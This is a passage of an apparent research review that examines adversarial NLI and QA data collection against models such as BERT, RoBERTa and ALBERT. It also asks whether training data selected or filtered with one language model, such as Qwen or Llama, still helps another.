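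The share of examples involving numbers fell from 40.8% in round 1 to 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3, while basic inferences rose from 31.4% to 50.2%. The decline in numerical examples seems to reflect a change in the passages, rather than training on the early rounds having fixed the weakness with numbers. Of all Wikipedia examples, 39.7% involved numbers, compared with 17.2% of news examples and 3.5% of fiction examples. Together with the figures for rounds 1 and 2, this implies a share of about 40% among the 200 Wikipedia examples in round 3, so the share did not decline on similar passages. RoBERTa may still have improved with numbers, since writers fooled it less often overall, but probably no more than with other inferences.

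Williams and colleagues also measured the average probability each model gave to the correct label, which would be 0.33 for guessing. The table shows the results for round 3. The models in the last two columns had trained on all three rounds.

| Inference | BERT, round 1 adversary | RoBERTa, round 3 adversary | RoBERTa, all rounds | ALBERT, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
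| Basic | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| References | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Tricky | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Outside reasoning | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The tricky examples were the least specific to RoBERTa. They misled BERT almost as much as they misled RoBERTa, and after training on all the rounds, RoBERTa came within 0.03 of ALBERT on them. Even after training on its own failures, RoBERTa remained 0.12 behind ALBERT on numbers and 0.13 behind on basic inferences. BERT's score of 0.34 on numbers is no better than guessing, so it doesn't show that BERT understood them.

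A second expert relabelled part of the data, and in the published version the two experts agreed on the main groups about 72% of the time. Small differences between the groups are therefore unreliable.

### Scores of later language models

GPT-3 (2020), given a few examples in its prompt and no training on the task, scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three rounds, according to conference slides by Nie and colleagues. It did best on round 3, which suggests that the order of difficulty for the encoders does not hold for every model, but the evidence is weak because all three scores are close to chance.

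*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) tested a language model with 0.8 billion parameters that received the passage and hypothesis as graphs of simple statements. After training on SNLI alone, it scored 28.5%, 33.0% and 32.8% on rounds 1, 2 and 3. Further training on all three rounds of Adversarial NLI raised these scores to 57.6%, 48.0% and 44.9%, which match the original order of difficulty. Data collected against BERT and RoBERTa therefore still helped a much newer model, although there was no comparison with an equal amount of extra ordinary data. On rounds 2 and 3, the model's final scores were within about two points of those of the RoBERTa that saw only hypotheses.

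In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters and three Mistral models. With examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, the larger models far outperformed a fine-tuned BERT on the round 3 development set, but none exceeded 70%. Almost every example in that set shared some text with the pretraining data, probably because the passages came from public sources, but Madaan and colleagues found no convincing sign that this had raised the scores.

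Two years later, Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, reported similar results for much smaller open models. On round 3, the macro-F1 score (F1 averaged over the three labels) was 66.8 for Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, 64.1 for Qwen 3 with 30 billion, and 63.9 for Phi-4. Each score is the best of several prompt designs.

Both studies used only round 3, so they cannot show whether it is still harder than round 1 for large language models. Their results are also not an upper limit on performance, since stronger systems now exist.

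Label noise limits how high a score can go, but it does not explain the difference between rounds. Williams and colleagues disagreed with the labels of 3.3% of examples in round 1, 2.5% in round 2 and 2.2% in round 3, and considered roughly another 3 to 5% ambiguous. The checkers agreed with the writer's label about 84 to 86% of the time in every round, similar to the rates for SNLI and MNLI. However, examples resting on a debatable opinion were three times as common in round 3 as in round 1, which is one sign of greater subjectivity.

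If about 7% of round 3 is mislabelled or ambiguous, noise could account for at most a quarter of the failures of a model that scores 70%, but most of the failures of a model that scores 90%. The true figure may be higher than 7%. When Madaan and colleagues read 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's mistakes on MNLI, they found some ambiguity in every one, but they did not examine its mistakes on Adversarial NLI.

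## Twenty rounds of adversarial collection and a test on a newer model

Apart from one small experiment with ELECTRA, the adversarial studies so far compared new data with older datasets, whose writers had different instructions and different pay. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed those differences by assigning workers at random, and found that adversarial data usually made models worse on tests that weren't written to fool a model. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one round of collection was too short a trial, so they ran 20 rounds against RoBERTa and then trained a newer model, ALBERT, on the resulting data.

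### Writers assigned at random

Kaushik and colleagues paid three groups of workers to write reading-comprehension questions about the same pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third saw no model. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. The first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay. The 741 workers wrote roughly 150,000 questions.

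A question that fools a model may be useful because the model failed on it, or because someone was trying to be difficult. To separate these effects, Kaushik and colleagues built three training sets for each adversary, with equal numbers of questions about each passage:

- questions that fooled the adversary
- questions drawn at random from everything that people wrote against it
- questions drawn at random from those that people wrote without a model.

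Each of the three BERT sets had about 11,300 questions, and each of the ELECTRA sets had about 14,600. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa on every set, with ten runs each. RoBERTa was never an adversary in this study, so all of its adversarial training data had been collected against other models.

They tested the models on the three adversarial sets from Bartolo and colleagues and on 12 other reading-comprehension datasets. The table shows the average change in exact match, in points, from training on the random draw of adversarial questions instead of ordinary ones.

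| Adversary | Trained model | Three adversarial test sets | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | BERT | +1.7 | −3.0 |
| BERT | ELECTRA | +3.3 | −1.4 |
| BERT | RoBERTa | +9.3 | −1.3 |
| ELECTRA | BERT | +1.4 | −0.7 |
| ELECTRA | ELECTRA | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| ELECTRA | RoBERTa | +5.5 | −0.6 |

Adversarial questions helped on adversarial tests and hurt slightly elsewhere, whichever models were involved. The losses would be larger without DROP, one of the 12 datasets, whose creators also used an adversary. For example, RoBERTa's loss with BERT's data would be 2.6 points instead of 1.3.

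Training only on the questions that had fooled the adversary was usually worse. When trained on the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 9.8 points lower on the 12 datasets than when trained on ordinary questions, and RoBERTa scored 5.9 points lower. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, BERT fell from 35.1% to 23.5%. Faulty questions may explain part of this. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a question whose recorded answer is wrong will usually count as fooling a good model. Kaushik and colleagues concluded that trying to fool a model probably matters more than succeeding, which agrees with the earlier ELECTRA experiment.

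### Whether the pairing mattered

Models did not gain the most on the adversarial tests from questions written against them, which suggests that the questions had not overfitted to their adversary. ELECTRA gained 3.3 points from questions written against BERT and 0.5 from questions written against ELECTRA, while BERT gained about the same from either set. RoBERTa gained the most, although no questions were written against it.

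However, the figures for BERT and ELECTRA are hard to trust. Ordinary questions from the BERT sets and the ELECTRA sets should train a model about equally well. They did for RoBERTa, which scored 40.0% and 40.5% on the questions that had beaten BiDAF. But BERT scored 30.1% when trained on ordinary questions from the BERT sets and 10.8% when trained on those from the ELECTRA sets, even though there were more of the latter. With the same change, ELECTRA dropped from 32.5% to 19.3%. Something other than the questions must have differed between those training runs. Some ELECTRA rows in the published tables also repeat other rows almost exactly, which looks like a copying error.

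RoBERTa's results are more consistent, and there is weak evidence that they depend on model family. The table shows RoBERTa's exact-match scores after training on the random draws.

| Test questions | Trained on questions written against BERT | Trained on questions written against ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|
| Beat BiDAF | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| Beat BERT | 31.3 | 28.1 |
| Beat RoBERTa | 21.3 | 15.8 |

The two kinds of data were equally useful for questions that BiDAF had answered incorrectly. The data written against BERT was better by 3.2 points on questions BERT had gotten wrong and by 5.5 points on those RoBERTa had gotten wrong. ELECTRA's pretraining differs from theirs, so BERT and RoBERTa may share weaknesses that ELECTRA lacks. The standard deviations across runs were between one and about two points, so random seeds alone probably do not explain the larger gap, but the two training sets also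 covered different passages.

The kinds of question people wrote also depended partly on the adversary. Both models seem to have been good at dates, and writers responded by asking about them less. Among the held-out questions for BERT, 148 ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 103 in the random draw and 50 of those that fooled BERT. Questions about dates fell similarly with ELECTRA. Questions that need numerical reasoning became more common only against BERT. In samples of 100, they rose from 7 among ordinary questions to 18 in the random draw, compared with 10 and 9 for ELECTRA. A successor trained on the BERT questions could benefit from the extra numerical ones only if it was also weak at numerical reasoning, but a successor trained on either set would get fewer questions about dates.

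Adding the new questions to the adversary's original training data of 23,100 ordinary examples limited the drop in scores. With questions written against BERT, RoBERTa's average score on the 12 datasets fell by 0.7 points, and its score on the adversarial tests rose by 8.3 points. With questions written against ELECTRA, the average fell by 0.8 points and the adversarial score rose by 2.4 points.

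### Twenty rounds on ten passages

The adversaries in that study never changed, so writers could keep using any trick that worked. Wallace and colleagues expected the benefits of adversarial collection to appear only over many rounds, as retraining the adversary made old tricks fail and writers had to look for new ones. Doing this across thousands of passages could take years, so they used only ten passages from old books, including a biography of Michael Faraday, an account of yellow-fever experiments and a story about a squirrel cage.

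The task was natural language inference with two labels instead of three. A hypothesis either definitely followed from the passage or did not. Three separate groups of about 100 to 120 workers wrote the hypotheses under different conditions:

- **No model.** Workers wrote hypotheses without seeing any predictions. This is the ordinary data.
- **Static.** Workers wrote against a RoBERTa trained on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, which stayed the same for all 20 rounds.
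- **Dynamic.** Workers began with the same RoBERTa, but Wallace and colleagues retrained it after every round on everything this group had written so far.

Each group wrote 550 hypotheses per round, or 11,000 over the twenty rounds. At least three other workers then labelled each one without seeing the writer's label. A hypothesis stayed if all three agreed, or if four out of five agreed after two more had voted. This left 7,684 ordinary, 7,102 static and 6,911 dynamic examples.

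In the last round, one worker in the ordinary group wrote that Michael Faraday's mother was named Margaret, which the passage states almost directly. A worker in the dynamic group wrote that Michael had at least nine uncles and aunts, which the retrained RoBERTa got wrong. To accept this statement, a reader has to notice that Faraday's father was the third of ten children and work out that the father's siblings were Michael's uncles and aunts.

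The test set had to avoid favouring any group. Three of the paper's authors wrote 680 examples about the ten passages, and five other researchers wrote 320, all without interacting with a model. Fifteen workers labelled each example, and Wallace and colleagues dropped the 21 on which nine or fewer chose the intended label, leaving 979. Individual workers agreed with the intended label 93.2% of the time.

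For the first four rounds, RoBERTa did best with ordinary data. Its accuracy with ordinary data then levelled off, while adversarial data kept helping. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa scored 84.4% with dynamic data and made 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, even though the ordinary set was 11% larger. That implies an accuracy of about 78.9% with ordinary data. Accuracy with static data was in between, and the differences between all three were statistically significant.

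The number of rounds may not be the main reason the two studies disagree. The static group faced a fixed adversary, as in Kaushik and colleagues' study, yet its data also ended up better than ordinary data. The studies also differ in how much people wrote about each passage. Kaushik and colleagues' training sets had three or four questions per passage, while Wallace and colleagues' had about 700 hypotheses. People who write freely about the same passage will probably start to repeat themselves long before they reach 700, and an adversary gives them a reason to look for new ideas. Repetition is less of a problem for a team that wants a few questions about each of many passages.

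Neither result is likely to depend on a single worker, but only Kaushik and colleagues reported assigning workers at random. Wallace and colleagues ran the three groups in parallel at the same time of day and let no one join more than one. One group could still have attracted better writers.

### How the adversarial hypotheses differed

Wallace and colleagues compared the three datasets after cutting them to the same size. To measure similarity, they found the closest other hypothesis to each hypothesis, measured the overlap in wording, and averaged the results. The hypothesis-only score is the accuracy of a RoBERTa model given only the hypotheses, without the passages. The last row counts only hypotheses that share more than 90% of their words with the passage.

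| | Ordinary | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other hypothesis | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level (US school grade) | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Hypothesis-only accuracy | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| High-overlap hypotheses that follow from the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

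The dynamic hypotheses contained about 8% more distinct words, but they were also 20% longer, which weakens this as evidence of greater variety. The dynamic data was also the most varied by the similarity score, which depends less on length.

The last two rows concern shortcuts, which are patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the inference. The more common label covered 58.5% of the ordinary data, 56.3% of the static data and 54.6% of the dynamic data. The hypothesis-only model beat a constant guess of that label by about 17, 13 and 15 points. Its gain was still smaller on both adversarial sets than on the ordinary set, but accounting for label balance shrinks the difference between ordinary and dynamic data from six points to two.

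The overlap shortcut almost disappeared in the dynamic data. A hypothesis that repeated the passage's wording was about 13 points more likely to be true than the average hypothesis in the ordinary data, but only two points more likely in the dynamic data. A model trained on the dynamic data would learn little from overlap alone, whatever its architecture, so this benefit should carry over to a successor model.

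### No gain beyond the ten passages

The expert test set was not adversarial, but it covered the same ten passages as the training data. Wallace and colleagues also tested the models on two outside datasets, a part of MNLI drawn from different sources than MNLI's training data and HANS, a set of sentence pairs built to detect reliance on word overlap. Models from all three groups scored about the same on both, as did the RoBERTa trained without any of the new data.

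The 20 rounds showed only that adversarial data can help with ordinary questions about passages the model has trained on, which does not overturn Kaushik and colleagues' finding about outside tests. The null result on HANS is a little surprising because overlap helped so little in the dynamic data. But there were only ten passages, and RoBERTa had already trained on about a million examples.

Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, found something similar with a much larger adversarial set. They trained one RoBERTa model on Adversarial NLI alone, another on SNLI and MNLI, and a third on all three datasets. They compared the models on about 3,100 SNLI and MNLI examples, each labelled by 100 people. The models showed no clear difference in accuracy, but the one trained only on adversarial data was much more confident in its answers, including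 on examples where people disagreed. The model trained on all three datasets did not have this problem.

Li and Michael suspect that the checks on adversarial data cause the overconfidence by removing examples on which people disagree. Wallace and colleagues' checks were also strict, rejecting 37% of the dynamic hypotheses and 30% of the ordinary ones. A newer model trained on such data could become overconfident too, even if it shared none of the adversary's weaknesses.

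### ALBERT as the successor

Wallace and colleagues next addressed the worry Lowell and colleagues had raised about active learning. They trained the largest ALBERT model on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER, as they had trained RoBERTa, and then trained a separate copy on each of the three new datasets.

| ALBERT's training data | Accuracy | Wrong answers out of 979 |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI and FEVER | 69.1% | about 303 |
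| The same plus ordinary data | 83.1% | about 165 |
| The same plus static data | 84.6% | about 151 |
| The same plus dynamic data | 85.8% | about 139 |

The datasets ranked in the same order for the newer model as for RoBERTa, so the dynamic data was useful beyond the model it was collected against. If it had been strongly overfitted to RoBERTa, it would have ranked last, because its writers had spent 20 rounds adapting to RoBERTa's remaining weaknesses.

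But the advantage was smaller. Dynamic data cut ALBERT's error rate from 16.9% to 14.2%, a reduction of

(16.9 − 14.2) / 16.9 = 16%

compared with 26% for RoBERTa. In points of accuracy, ALBERT gained 2.7 and RoBERTa about 5.5. Wallace and colleagues also noted that the lead of dynamic over static data was smaller for ALBERT.

Most of ALBERT's improvement did not depend on an adversary. Dynamic adversarial data raised its accuracy by 16.7 points, but ordinary data about the ten passages, written by people who never saw a model, raised it by 14.0 points, or 84% as much.

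Model-specific data may explain the smaller advantage, but ALBERT also had fewer errors left to fix, because it was already about four points better than RoBERTa with ordinary data. If the 93.2% agreement among people is roughly the most a model can reach, dynamic data closed about 38% of the remaining gap for RoBERTa and 27% for ALBERT. ALBERT still benefited less, but the difference between the two models is smaller on this measure.

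### What a test of 979 items can detect

An accuracy of 85.8% on 979 items has a standard error of

√(0.858 × 0.142 / 979) = 1.1 percentage points

and the other two scores have standard errors of about 1.2. The difference between static and dynamic data, 1.2 points, is therefore about as large as the uncertainty in a single score. It amounts to about 12 test items. The difference between ordinary and dynamic data is about 26 items.

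These standard errors overstate the uncertainty of a comparison, because all the models answered the same items. An item that both models get right, or both get wrong, cannot favour either. McNemar's test, which Wallace and colleagues used for RoBERTa, looks only at the items on which exactly one of the two models is right:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

where b is the number of items that only the first model gets right, and c is the number that only the second gets right. A z above 1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

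Wallace and colleagues did not report this test for ALBERT, and the accuracies give only the difference between b and c. If the ordinary and dynamic versions of ALBERT differed on 120 items, with the dynamic version correct on 73 and the ordinary version correct on 47, then z = 26 / √120 = 2.4, which is significant. If they differed on 250 items, with the same difference of 26, z would be 1.6, which is not significant.

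Under the earlier formula for shared errors, the 26-item difference is significant if the two versions differ on fewer than about 180 items, which requires an error correlation above 0.3. Both versions started from the same network and learned about the same ten passages, so their errors are probably correlated more strongly than that. Even different language models often reach 0.3 or more. The advantage of dynamic over ordinary data is therefore probably too large to be an accident of which items were in the test.

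For the 12-item difference between static and dynamic data to be statistically significant, the two versions would have to differ on fewer than about 36 items. That would require an error correlation of about 0.85, which is much less plausible. The ALBERT results therefore do not show that retraining the adversary made the data more useful to a successor.

Chance differences between training runs, as well as the choice of test items, could affect the results. Wallace and colleagues trained RoBERTa with five random seeds, but gave a single accuracy for each of ALBERT's datasets without reporting how much it varied between runs. In its notes on the ALBERT models, Google Research (2020) warned against reading much into slight improvements because the scores are sensitive to fine-tuning settings. A gap of 1.2 points is slight in this sense, and 2.7 may be too. A different set of workers could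 also have written better or worse data.

The same uncertainty applies to the claim that the advantage shrank. If each pair of models differed on 130 to 180 items, each advantage has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.4 points, and the drop from 5.5 points to 2.7 is about one and a half to two standard errors. We would expect a drop if the data were partly specific to RoBERTa, but the true drop could easily be smaller, or zero.

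### The missing native data

Nobody ran 20 rounds against ALBERT. Without that native data, there is no way to calculate the share of the gain kept, and the range of possible answers is wide. If native dynamic data had brought ALBERT to 86.0%, then the data written against RoBERTa would have kept

(85.8 − 83.1) / (86.0 − 83.1) = 2.7 / 2.9 = 93%

of the gain. If native data had helped ALBERT as much as it helped RoBERTa, by 5.5 points, the share would be 49%. RoBERTa's own gain cannot stand in for ALBERT's, because a stronger model may gain less from any data.

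Even for a team that expected to change models, dynamic data was probably still the better choice for a large dataset about these ten passages. It cost about twice as much per example, so the fair comparison is with twice as much ordinary data, but RoBERTa's learning curve suggests that the extra ordinary data would have added little.

The answer could be different for a small dataset. RoBERTa did better with ordinary data during the first four rounds, when each group had written only 2,200 hypotheses. Wallace and colleagues tested ALBERT only on the data from all 20 rounds, so it is unknown how many rounds it would have taken for adversarial data to help ALBERT more than ordinary data. If the advantage is smaller for a newer model, it probably takes more rounds to appear.

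### How new ALBERT was

ALBERT was about two months newer than RoBERTa. *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019) came out in July 2019, and *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) came out in September. Wallace and colleagues used the second version of ALBERT, which Google Research (2019) released late that year. Both models were about two years old by the time Wallace and colleagues published their results in 2021.

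The two models were also trained on much the same text. Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 160 gigabytes of books, Wikipedia, news, web pages and stories. Lan and colleagues got their best results from an ALBERT trained on that text and the extra text used for XLNet. Soricut and Lan (2019), in *ALBERT*, a post on Google's research site, describe ALBERT's training data as the same larger dataset used for XLNet and RoBERTa.

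The differences are mostly in the network and in one part of the training:

| | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 355 million | 235 million |
| Layers | 24, each with its own parameters | One set of parameters, applied 12 times |
| Numbers representing each word in a layer | 1,024 | 4,096 |
| Pretraining task | Predict hidden words | Predict hidden words and the order of two passages |
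| Accuracy on MNLI | 90.2% | 90.6% |

Replacing RoBERTa with ALBERT was a small upgrade. The two encoders are of the same generation, have nearly the same accuracy on ordinary inference, and learned the task from the same SNLI, MNLI and FEVER examples. ALBERT probably shared any of RoBERTa's gaps that came from those examples or from the pretraining text, which would have helped the data transfer. The test gives little information about transfer to a successor that has different training data or is much larger.

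ALBERT still differed enough from RoBERTa to make the test worth running. After the same training on Adversarial NLI, ALBERT's lead over RoBERTa was much larger on the third round, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa, than on the first. The two models were pretrained on nearly the same text, so gaps in that text are unlikely to explain why the third round was so much harder for RoBERTa. The network or the training method must have mattered as well. ALBERT could already handle some of what made those examples hard for RoBERTa. If the same was true of the ten passages, some of the dynamic data would have taught it nothing new.

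## Data selected with one language model and used to train another

Current language models differ from each other more than ALBERT and RoBERTa did. Developers now mostly use models to select existing training examples or generate new ones, rather than to choose what people should label. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 trained a second model on such data, but few included the baselines needed to calculate what share of the gain carried over.

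Most of the models here belong to two families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Each family comes in several sizes, and the "8B" in a name like Qwen3-8B means about eight billion parameters. Models of different sizes in the same generation of a family usually share most of their design and pretraining text, while models from different families differ in both.

### A selection made with Qwen and reused on Llama

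Zhang, Wang and Li (2026), in *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples*, chose 1,000 training examples from a pool of 50,000 instructions with answers. The pool covered eight domains, including mathematics, code and dialogue. Their method, Mixture-then-Select, has two steps, and they ran both with Qwen3-8B:

1. They fine-tuned the model on small trial sets with different proportions of the domains, and used the results to predict how many examples to take from each domain.
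2. They gave every example a value, an estimate of how much training on that example alone would help, and took the highest-valued examples in each domain.

They measured the result by the model's loss on held-out examples, which is high when the model gives the correct answers a low probability:

utility = (loss before training − loss after training) / loss before training

A utility of 0.28 means that training cut the loss by 28%, averaged over the eight domains. A negative utility means that training made the model worse.

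The main baseline for Mixture-then-Select was stratified sampling, which takes equal numbers from every domain and picks the highest-valued examples within each. This is harder to beat than a random sample. On Qwen3-8B, Mixture-then-Select scored 0.694, stratified sampling 0.666 and a random sample 0.549.

The advantage disappeared when Llama-3.2-3B was trained on the examples chosen with Qwen. That selection scored 0.030 below stratified sampling (p = 0.45, so a gap of this size could easily be chance). Recomputing the examples' values with Llama, while keeping the proportions found with Qwen, gave a selection that scored 0.281, compared with 0.190 for stratified sampling (a difference of +0.091, p = 0.0067). Each comparison used five training runs. Judging by the p-values, the change from −0.030 to +0.091 is about three standard errors, so recomputing the values probably helped.

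The share of the gain kept is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues reported the reused selection only as a difference from stratified sampling. If that baseline was the one that scored 0.190, the reused selection scored 0.160. A random sample scored 0.076, so the share would be

(0.160 − 0.076) / (0.281 − 0.076) = 41%

Even the 0.281 is only partly native, since the proportions came from Qwen. Nobody searched for the best proportions for Llama.

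Zhang and colleagues conclude that the proportions carry over between model families but the rankings within each domain do not. However, when they reused the Qwen selection on Llama-3.1-8B, it beat stratified sampling by 0.070 (p = 0.011), which fits poorly with that conclusion. Both successors are Llama models, so the change of family cannot fully explain the selection's failure on the smaller one. The smaller model's size, or how Meta trained it, may also have mattered.

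Simpler methods did much worse on Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the utility of 1,000 examples chosen without regard to domain. The examples used for Llama were those selected with Qwen. EL2N scores an example by the size of the model's prediction errors on it, and LESS scores it by how closely its effect on the model's parameters matches the effect of a few target examples.

| Selection | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
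|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.549 | 0.076 |
| Highest values in the whole pool | 0.603 | −0.203 |
| EL2N | 0.567 | −0.244 |
| LESS | 0.548 | −0.238 |

Training on each of the three selections made Llama worse than it had been before. This is not strong evidence that the data were model-specific, because EL2N and LESS barely differed from random selection even on Qwen, so there was little benefit to lose on Llama. There was also no comparison with EL2N or LESS scores computed on Llama, so a narrow selection might have harmed this small model whichever model had made it.

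Using the same scores but spreading the selection across domains reduced the damage, mostly in larger selections. With 5,000 examples ranked by Qwen's EL2N scores, Mixture-then-Select reached +0.020 on Llama, compared with −0.107 for the highest-scoring examples overall. With 1,000 examples, the figures were −0.122 and −0.244.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2-72B on the data selected with Qwen3-8B. The 72B model scored higher than the 8B model on three of four benchmarks, but a model nine times larger probably would anyway. They did not train the 72B model on any other data or report its scores before training, so this result provides almost no evidence about transfer.

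### Choosing examples with typical gradients

In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had more success using a small model to choose data for larger ones. Their method, GrADS, uses gradients, which show how training on an example would change a model. A large gradient usually means that the model predicts the example poorly.

GrADS first trains the selecting model once through the whole pool and records two gradients for each example, one at the layer that takes in words and one at the layer that predicts the next word. It averages each gradient over the words in the example, adds the two averages, and keeps the examples whose totals are in the most common range. This leaves out examples with unusually small gradients, which the model has mostly learned already, and those with unusually large ones, which are often noisy or too hard.

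The data consisted of Chinese questions and answers about medicine, law and finance, and GrADS kept half of each pool. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared native selections with selections made by Qwen1.5-1.8B, and both with a random half. They scored the trained models partly by BLEU, which measures how closely the wording of an answer matches a reference answer. Averaged over the three subjects, the BLEU gains over random data come out as follows:

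| Trained model | GrADS, native | GrADS, from the 1.8B model | Share kept | LESS, native | LESS, from the 1.8B model | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 3.3 | 2.9 | 87% | 2.8 | 1.2 | 43% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 2.3 | 2.2 | 99% | 1.4 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.5 | 2.5 | 103% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 102% |

They also trained Qwen1.5-14B on data selected with the 1.8B model in all three subjects, but they selected data with the 14B model itself only in finance. In that subject, training on the 1.8B model's selection gave 95% of the GrADS gain from the 14B model's own selection.

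With GrADS, changing the model family hurt performance no more than changing the model size. Llama and ChatGLM did about as well with data selected by the small Qwen model as with data they selected themselves, while the larger Qwen did slightly worse. LESS, which also uses gradients, transferred less well to two of the three models. The selection method therefore mattered at least as much as which models selected the data and trained on it. The same was true in Liu, Wang and colleagues' own comparison on the 14B model, where LESS kept 91% of its gain and a method based on how predictable the text was kept 73%.

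GrADS may transfer well because much of its benefit comes from avoiding examples that are bad for any model. When Liu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-7B on the half of each pool with the smallest gradients, the model achieved 65% to 81% of the BLEU gain from GrADS, so dropping examples with large gradients accounts for most of the gain. If those examples are noisy, models of any family should assign them low probability.

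The test was also lenient because it selected half of each pool, and two unrelated selections of that size share about half their examples. Unrelated selections of 1,000 from 50,000 would share only about 2%. GrADS helped Qwen1.5-7B, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama3-8B with much smaller selections, but in those cases the same model was used for selection and training. The test also had only one random sample per pool and did not measure how much scores varied between training runs, so the differences between 87%, 99% and 103% may be due to chance.

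### Problems filtered by pass rate

Developers often train language models on problems with checkable answers by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct solutions. A problem's pass rate is the fraction of a model's attempts that are correct. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, explain why teams filter by it. They used GRPO, a common algorithm in which the model answers each problem several times. The training signal for answer i is its advantage:

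A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards) / standard deviation of all rewards

where r_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If four of eight answers are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The variance of the rewards is p(1 − p) for a pass rate p, and it is largest at 50%.

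A stronger successor could make such a filter obsolete. Suppose a team keeps a problem because its current model solves it half the time. The chance that eight attempts are all correct or all wrong is then less than 1%. If the next model solves the problem 95% of the time, all eight attempts will be correct in 0.95⁸ ≈ 66% of cases, so the model will usually learn nothing from it.

Bae and colleagues tested this kind of reuse on Qwen2.5-3B. They filtered the problems before training, either by that model's own pass rates or by those of the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model scored

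- 26.3% with unfiltered problems
- 26.3% with problems filtered by its own pass rates
- 28.4% with problems filtered by the larger model's pass rates.

The foreign filter was better than the native one, which gave no gain. When the pass rates were used to order problems by difficulty, the larger model's ordering again gave a higher score (27.8% compared with 26.7%). However, the foreign filter did better on only three of the five benchmarks. One benchmark, AIME, is so small that a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points and the overall average by about 0.7.

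The native filter may have failed because it relied on pass rates measured before reinforcement learning, when the model averaged 20.2%. Later in training, the model's pass rates may have been closer to those of a stronger model. Bae and colleagues' main method supports this explanation. They remeasured pass rates throughout training and kept only problems that were of medium difficulty for the model at that moment, which raised the average by 4.2 points. The larger model's filter produced half that gain.

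Developers do filter data with their own models. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how the developers of this model, which handles images and text, collected over a million science and mathematics problems with images. Their own partly trained model answered each question 16 times, and they discarded the questions it never solved or solved more than 75% of the time. A team that reused the remaining set for a later model would inherit both cut-offs.

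How well the set would still suit the later model depends on whether the same problems are hard for both models. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) compared Tulu and Llama models on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, counting a prompt as hard for a model if the model's answers received low average scores. More than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both models. UltraFeedback has roughly 60,000 prompts, so each quarter contains about 15,000, and fewer than 4,000 would be in both if the two rankings were unrelated.

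Two models can rank problems similarly by difficulty and still have quite different pass rates. In *Distributional Clarity* (2026), a Qwen2.5-7B model and an OctoThinker-8B model, both after reinforcement learning, attempted the same AIME problems 256 times each, and Qwen had the higher pass rate on most problems. A rule such as "keep problems solved between 25% and 75% of the time" would therefore select different problems for the two models. A rule based on ranking, such as "drop the hardest quarter", should carry over better, but *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* suggests that it could also become outdated, because prompts that could hurt one model's performance might be as useful as easier ones to a more capable model.

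*LegoEnv* (2026) reports a null result for a filter of this kind. The training set consisted of 1,516 simulated environments for AI agents. A teacher model had solved most of them in one to six of eight attempts and had never solved the other 220. After reinforcement learning on this set, Qwen3.8-27B's pass rate on the test rose from 37.6% to between 38.3% and 41.3%, depending on when training stopped. None of these gains was significant at the 5% level. The model's reward on the training environments kept rising after its test score had levelled off, so it was still learning, but not in a way that helped on the test. The experiment did not include environments filtered by Qwen's own pass rate or chosen at random, so it cannot show whether the teacher's filter caused the null result.

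### Preferences built from another model's mistakes

Preference data pairs a better response with a worse one, and the worse one often comes from a model. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such pairs for agents that do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. At each step of an expert's solution, they sampled an alternative action from the untrained model and discarded it if it matched the expert's. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model to identify the better of the two actions. Next they trained it to imitate the expert, and in some runs they added a final stage of reinforcement learning on the task itself.

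They sampled from the model itself so that the alternatives would resemble mistakes it was likely to make. This is a reason to expect the pairs to be somewhat more useful for that model than for others, but they also found that Qwen3-4B could use pairs collected with Qwen3-8B. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates.

| Training | Familiar tasks | Unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 85.0% | 83.6% |
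| The 8B model's pairs, then imitation | 88.6% | 91.0% |
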